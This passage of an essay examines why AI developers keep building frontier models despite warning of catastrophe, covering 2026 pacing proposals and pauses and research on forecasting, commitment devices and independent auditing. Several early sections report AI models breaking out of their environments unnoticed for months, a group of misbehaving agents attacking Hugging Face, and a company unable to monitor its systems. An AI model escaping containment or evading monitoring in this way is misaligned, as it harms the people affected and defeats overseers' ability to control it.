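A week later, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

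The signatories warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, said he would like the laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

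On 3 September OpenAI launched its newest model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Moments before Brockman's remark, according to the Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, the company had admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more break-ins by their models, six of them in a single day. Most had happened months earlier without the companies noticing.

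### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

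Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

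The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). In posts printed in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

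Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that each laboratory should set its own pace and that companies already had a strong reason to prevent harm because they would be liable for it. That reason weakens as the harm grows, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the idea of a pause. President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China.

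The companies that agreed with Amodei had not promised very much. Outsiders can check whether a company has let in evaluators, but they can't tell whether it is "pacing the frontier" without a definition of how fast is too fast. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. Competition and the prospect of enormous stock-market listings made that difficult, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety.

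### October to December 2026

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and two more models on 9 November. Its initial public offering on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

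In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before starting. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

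Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, it gave up nearly half its lead by waiting six weeks. But in September he had written that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it bought an extra year or two. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year, and the delay applied to one model at one company.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for the old and new dates. Anthropic had also told investors in its listing documents about a delay of more than a month in October. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that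 day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human capabilities, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes their statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

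Amodei now wants a law requiring every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with exceptions for safety research. The embedded evaluators have started work, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. At the start of December 2026, both companies had slowed some of their own work and were still asking for limits that would apply to everyone.

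### The reasons developers give

Amodei puts the benefits first in both of his essays. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Altman and Brockman mention scientific discovery, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks. These are good reasons to want the technology eventually, but they support building it now only if the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the danger avoided.

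Both companies also worry about who else would build AI. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he considers a global pause unlikely and wants democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible so they have room to slow down. Altman and Brockman say that competition between companies keeps power from becoming concentrated.

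One analyst's estimates weaken the claim that an American company can't slow down without handing the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies released their models later, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

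Another reason is that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too simple, and working on their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. OpenAI has also defended releasing each model and learning from its problems. The Down To Earth article, written by a psychologist, compares this to walking as close as possible to the edge of a cliff to see what the jump looks like.

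Amodei is probably right that researchers learn more about dangerous behaviour from models that can behave dangerously. But governments could have used a pause to work out how to inspect data centres or verify an agreement, and they would not have needed a more advanced model to start. Three years later, the employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately.

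In the November essay, Amodei also argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His earlier estimate of 25% is compatible with this view if he meant the chance that things go badly because people make the wrong choices.

Finally, he thinks Anthropic makes the whole industry safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He accepts that being in the lead gives a company more influence but also makes everyone else go faster.

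This last argument is about d, the difference made, and estimates of the overall danger can't test it. Two people could sign the same statement about extinction and agree that the chance of it is 25%, but disagree about whether Anthropic should exist. Suppose one thinks the chance would be 27% without Anthropic, because the other companies would be more careless. Her d is −2 percentage points, so she thinks closing the company would make things worse. The other thinks it would be 23% without Anthropic, because the company has made the race faster. His d is +2 points, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

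Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic stopped believing this, "we would stop". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz would also like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. The promise would mean more if Anthropic said in advance which results would make it stop.

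### Sales pitch or sincere warning?

Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation also sounds powerful enough for routine work, such as handling a customer's email. He does not accuse those who give the warnings of lying, since a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product.

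In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in 2024, AI researcher Andrew Ng lists several incentives for warning about AI's dangers. Companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, especially those that give their models away. Warnings also attract investors and attention, and they let a company present itself as the safe choice. Ng thinks some people begin with mild warnings, enjoy the praise, and become more alarmist to stay consistent with what they have already said. But he adds that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about policies.

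Alexander replies that many of these people gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. A 62-page record of a discussion in October 2013 shows Amodei debating the risk from superintelligence before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers. Altman wrote in early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

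This is strong evidence that Amodei's company did not create his belief, though business may still have influenced when he repeats it and which remedies he prefers. Even so, his proposals fit poorly with the theory that he is using regulation to protect Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies that comply with the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite, although Anthropic can afford auditors more easily than a small rival can.

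Huang, whose company sells the chips, and Zuckerberg have both generally played down the danger. If talk of extinction were mainly good for sales, we might expect to hear it from them too. Some people who do give warnings have risked or given up money to do so. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that the colleagues who stayed are.

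Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned about AI for many years, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers are too optimistic. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, their case is that young scientific fields tend to be overconfident, that money and glory make doubts easy to put aside, and that many researchers "are in denial about how hard the alignment problem is".

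Yudkowsky and Soares are certain that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so by their standards almost everyone else is an optimist. Ng would say that they have committed themselves too publicly to back down. We can only tell who is right by examining the arguments about alignment. But a developer who is optimistic about solving the problem could believe her own company is safe while her estimate of the risk to the world stayed high, as in the example of the five laboratories.

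### Which explanations fit

Underestimating the danger could explain why Huang carries on. It could also explain why Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. It can't by itself explain why people carry on when they put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, a risk that would stop most people from boarding a plane.

Part of the record fits the explanation that people fail to act on a risk because they feel little fear of it. Altman had written about human extinction since 2015, but the breach he felt "viscerally" was the one that affected his own company, and OpenAI paused some training after it. Loewenstein and his colleagues would predict this. However, the attack also gave OpenAI new evidence about its models and a security problem that it would have had to fix whether or not anyone was frightened.

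Amodei treated the same event as a disaster that almost happened. He wrote that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, and that every company should act as if it had happened to them. People who see a near miss this way tend to become more careful, and Anthropic's later delay is consistent with that. But the shuttle engineers' experience with the O-rings suggests that the industry may not stay alarmed if dozens more break-ins do little damage.

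The role of diffused responsibility is harder to judge. The employees who signed the July statement asked their government to act, and most went back to work. They may have felt that stopping the race was somebody else's job, as some developers did in the interview studies. But no employee could set up an international verification system alone, so asking a government to do it was a sensible use of their limited influence.

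If the race argument is right, developers will slow down when their rivals do. At Davos in January, Amodei indicated he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Tech Trenches mentions an Anthropic pledge from the first half of the year with a similar condition. In September the heads of most of Anthropic's main competitors said they wanted a slower pace. Anthropic kept releasing models, and in November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

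Amodei may still have meant his earlier offer. His rivals had offered only to slow down, and none had shown that it was doing so. Meta had refused to coordinate, Musk expected research to continue, and China had promised nothing. Amodei may also have meant only that a pause without China would be undesirable, which is how Mowshowitz reads him. But two of the reasons in his November essay, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would apply even if every rival stopped. If those reasons are enough for him to continue, the race does not fully explain his decision.

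Both companies slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. That counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which any pause is pointless, and against the theory that the warnings are only talk. But the pauses were short given the danger the companies' leaders describe, and we can't tell how much each company lost by them.

More disclosure could settle some of this. Evaluators could confirm when a training run was due to start and when it actually started, and companies could publish which results would make them stop. But nobody can observe what the industry would have looked like without Anthropic, so its effect on the overall risk will remain a matter of judgement. Public evidence also cannot show what a chief executive privately believes, since an essay takes little effort to write.

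Coxon and Hubinger come closest to a controlled comparison. They worked for the same company at the same time and said the same thing about the danger, yet Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their estimates of the risk can't explain the difference, but their jobs might. Coxon trained more capable models, so he could reasonably think that his work added to the danger. Hubinger leads a team that tries to make those models safe, and he could reasonably think that leaving would increase it. Both may have acted correctly on the same belief. The harder case is a colleague who shares that belief but stays to train the next model.

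## What gets people to act on a risk they accept

A developer who puts the chance of disaster at 25% and still trains the next model may misjudge how much her own work adds to the risk. She may also feel no fear, see the danger as her employer's problem, or have good reasons to continue. The first three cases would each need a different remedy, and good reasons need none. In the inequality b > f × r × d × L, better forecasts correct d and L, vivid stories raise f, personal accountability raises r, and penalties lower b. Some techniques change none of these terms but help people who have already decided to stop.

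### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting means predicting how a project will turn out from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story of a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

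The British government tried to make such forecasts harder to ignore. In 2003 the Treasury told officials to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects, and the next year the transport ministry adopted a set of standard corrections that Flyvbjerg had helped to produce. The method is to choose a class of similar projects, find out how far each one overran, and see where the new project would fall among them. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun by no more than 32%. Planners who think a motorway will cost £100 million should therefore ask for £132 million if they want an 80% chance of staying within budget, or £115 million if they are content with an even chance.

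The first recorded use was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, to reach about £320 million. Consultants working for the Scottish Parliament applied the corrections for rail and estimated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, found that the project team still claimed in 2005 to be more than 95% certain of staying within its funding, although data available at the time suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. The finished tram cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation.

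Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, measured cost overruns after the method became compulsory. Across 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, the average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in a Treasury study of 50 earlier public projects. The planners had aimed for half of the projects to stay within budget, and 62% did.

The method probably deserves only part of the credit. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects that did not use it, and they overran by just 7.7% on average. Those budgets did include a larger margin for error, meant to give each project a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% did. When Park applied the same margin to the British projects, they came in 4.7% under budget on average. She could only count completed projects, so the worst failures may be missing from the data for both countries.

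*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results for the method. One exception was a study of a large Danish public project, where the method did not improve cost estimates. Another study applied it to 57 dams financed by the World Bank. The method would have prevented some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and it did not improve the results overall. Sponsors who know that officials will raise their first estimate can also defeat the method by submitting a low one.

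A catastrophe with no precedent has no obvious reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than anything on record. Cantarelli and colleagues mention fusion power plants, which nobody has built, so forecasters have to use other projects that were similarly new and complex. For human extinction, the estimate depends largely on which class the forecaster chooses. A developer could compare AI with earlier inventions that people thought would end the world, none of which did, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often been fatal to less capable ones.

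She can still forecast parts of the problem this way, using records of how often AI agents have broken out of test environments and how often safety work finishes on schedule. She could also compare official estimates of accident rates with what happened. NASA's managers, for instance, underestimated the chance of losing a shuttle by a factor of nearly 1,500. One such case isn't enough to judge how far to trust a confident estimate of safety, but fifty would be.

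### Arguing against one's own estimate

Without good records, people can at least test their own reasoning. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied supporters and opponents of the death penalty, who tend to find fault only with studies that disagree with them. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The question reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did, both in this experiment and in a second one on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

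A dam inspector could ask the same question. If a stability test fails and she asks herself whether she would have rerun it had it passed, she may notice that she reruns only the tests that fail.

The technique works on experts too. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car after suggesting either a high or a low price. The suggestion swayed their valuations, but less so for those first asked to list arguments against it. An engineer who has just heard her manager's figure for the risk is in a similar position.

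A more popular technique is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington did the research behind it in 1989. People in their experiments gave more reasons, and more specific ones, for an event when they imagined it as certain than when they imagined it as only possible. It made little difference whether they placed the event in the past or the future, so the benefit seems to come from certainty. The researchers counted the reasons but did not check whether they were correct, so the experiments don't support the claim, often made by management writers, that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

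In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its pros and cons, did. That's useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment couldn't establish whether they were. None of these studies followed people who had a dangerous project of their own to give up.

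### Stories for people who feel no danger

Engineers who can list a technology's risks may still not connect them with their own work. Nahar, Yang and colleagues found this attitude at a technology company that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI), the practice of looking for harms an AI system might cause (*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, 2025). The company had templates, training and a team to promote them, but data scientists skipped the sections on fairness, and one team filled in its forms after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

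The researchers thought that news stories about biased hiring software had become too familiar to affect anyone, so they built an AI system that writes short fictional stories about the reader's own product. The stories are meant to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the wheelchair-accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

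They then tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only people who already cared, they advertised it as a study of how to evaluate machine learning. Each participant first looked for possible harms from one of their own projects without any stories. Participants then looked for a different kind of harm from the same project, with either two of these stories or two plainer ones of similar length.

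| | Plain stories | Surprising stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

One participant, who worked on software that writes code, began by saying that he didn't really believe in responsible AI. He spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. He called his first story very implausible, but then admitted that his system could favour code written by English speakers.

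Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants to ask what they had done since. All six who replied from the group with surprising stories described changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people to supply data. The three who replied from the other group had done little or nothing. Nine replies are too few to rely on, especially since people who had made changes had more reason to answer.

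The experiment is good evidence that a story can get an indifferent engineer to spend ten more minutes thinking about harm. It is less clear whether the stories worked by stirring emotion, because they also told participants about harms they had not thought of. No participant was continuing work they believed could be catastrophic, and none reported stopping a project. A vivid story can also make a harm seem more likely than it is.

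A much larger test took place in November 1983, when about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys a Kansas town. Polls before and after found little change in opinions about nuclear policy. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed", and some historians think it contributed to his later interest in arms control. He already disliked nuclear weapons, so the film was at most part of the reason. Unlike most viewers, he could change nuclear policy, and fear has more effect on people who can act on it.

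### Plans and limits made in advance

Someone who has decided to act may still fail to do it. An if-then plan ties the action to a particular moment, as in "If the factor of safety comes out below the required figure, I will send the calculation to the regulator that day". In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 people, and found that the plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If half of all people succeed, that means about 65 in 100 people with a plan succeed and 35 in 100 without one.

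If-then plans can have much smaller effects outside the laboratory. In a trial that Katherine Milkman and her colleagues published in 2011, an American company invited its employees to free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary reminder came, compared with 37% of those whose reminder had a space to write down the day and time they would go, though the space cost almost nothing to print. If-then plans mostly help with forgetting and missed opportunities, so they are less likely to help an engineer who remembers what she meant to do but whose client threatens to leave.

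Someone who accepts a risk may still need a limit that she can't easily remove. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance the bank would give to charity if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who had been offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not. The difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake.

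Companies can also set limits on themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards Anthropic would need in place before its models reached each one. Anthropic would pause development and deployment "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", a condition quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

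Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment, according to PC Gamer and Firstpost. Anthropic said that governments had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety, and that safety discussions had made little headway at the federal level. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the old policy had not kept up with the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic also thought keeping the rule would not make the world safer while competitors pressed ahead, which is the race argument. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and did not work at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific ones. He prefers goals that the company aims for but does not promise to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the specific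 commitments with a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have done no good. But it already had strong competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when there is pressure to continue. The smokers had handed their money to a bank and could not argue with the urine test, whereas Anthropic judged its own safeguards and could rewrite the rule at any time. If it thought a pause would be pointless with a rival close behind, it could have said so at the start and specified how close. That promise would have sounded weaker, but outsiders could have checked whether the company kept it. Anthropic later announced a delay to its next model that no such promise required, so dropping the pledge does not seem to have ended all restraint.

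### Names, penalties and inspectors

Giving a specific person a job is an easy way to make action more likely. In 1975, the psychologist Thomas Moriarty had an assistant leave a radio on a blanket at a New York beach and another assistant steal it. When the radio's owner had asked the person on the next blanket to watch his things, 95% tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when he had only asked for a light. The danger and the number of bystanders were the same in both cases.

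Anthropic's original policy did a version of this by requiring the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. But naming a responsible person is not enough by itself. The inspectors at Brumadinho signed the dam's stability certificate when their firm stood to lose a client if they refused.

Liability works on b by making a dangerous choice less profitable. American firms buy insurance against workers' injuries, and large firms with bad records pay higher premiums. The economist Kip Viscusi estimates that deaths at work would be up to a third more common without this system. Liability works less well for rare disasters, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion could save $30 million by leaving out a safeguard, but doing so would add a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the firm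 expects to pay only $10 million of it, so it leaves the safeguard out. If the law made the firm insure against the full $10 billion, leaving out the safeguard would raise its premium by about $100 million, so it would pay for the safeguard. Required insurance would not work for a disaster that killed everyone, because no insurer could cover it.

Firms can also avoid liability by putting dangerous work into small companies with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that this motive had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

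Dissenters often suffer for speaking up, which gives them a personal reason to keep quiet. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employer fired her or changed her duties, or she quit under pressure. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the law often gives them a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Protection and payment may encourage people to speak up, although health care differs from other industries in many ways. It would be hard to reward someone this way for reporting a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, because there is no money to recover.

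Outside inspectors can help if the firm they inspect does not control them. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment there with 473 factories. In half of them, the factory chose and paid its own auditor as usual. In the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

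This experiment is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because it was randomised and the people in it had real money at stake. It is also relevant to Brumadinho, where Vale hired the firm that certified its dam after two others had refused. Similarly, the evaluators now working inside AI companies are there because the companies invited them. Someone must also be able to act on an honest report, as in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a factory that polluted heavily. Flyvbjerg wants independent bodies to review forecasts for public projects and halt projects with inflated benefits. He also wants professional or even criminal penalties for people who keep producing misleading figures.

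### When biologists stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

By 1974 joining DNA from different species had become much easier. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other gave them DNA from animal viruses. Several signers worked in the field themselves. No accident had happened, and the signers had no legal power to stop anyone, but by Berg's account scientists all over the world complied.

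The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger. For riskier experiments they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. Some participants had opposed any restriction, including James Watson, who had signed the original letter. Lawyers warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone got hurt, and several participants thought this did much to bring about an agreement. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules for everyone it funded.

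Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

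The American government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories discovered that they had mishandled live anthrax and shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but officials treated these events as warnings. In October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists to suspend those under way. The NIH later exempted about half of the 21 affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding until officials had written stricter rules.

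Each of these pauses covered a short list of experiments, so scientists could tell whether their own work was on it. Other research continued, and the people affected expected to resume their work once there were rules. They therefore gave up time rather than their careers, which kept b low in the inequality. Everyone in the field was supposed to stop at once, which weakened the race argument, and it would have been hard to publish a forbidden experiment without colleagues noticing. Many of the scientists also depended on the same funder. The pauses ended when scientists or officials had agreed on precautions, without anyone having to show that the experiments were safe.

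Little money was at stake in any of these cases. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of joining DNA in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, but Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the method, was not founded until 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California in San Francisco, who were racing a team at Harvard to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.
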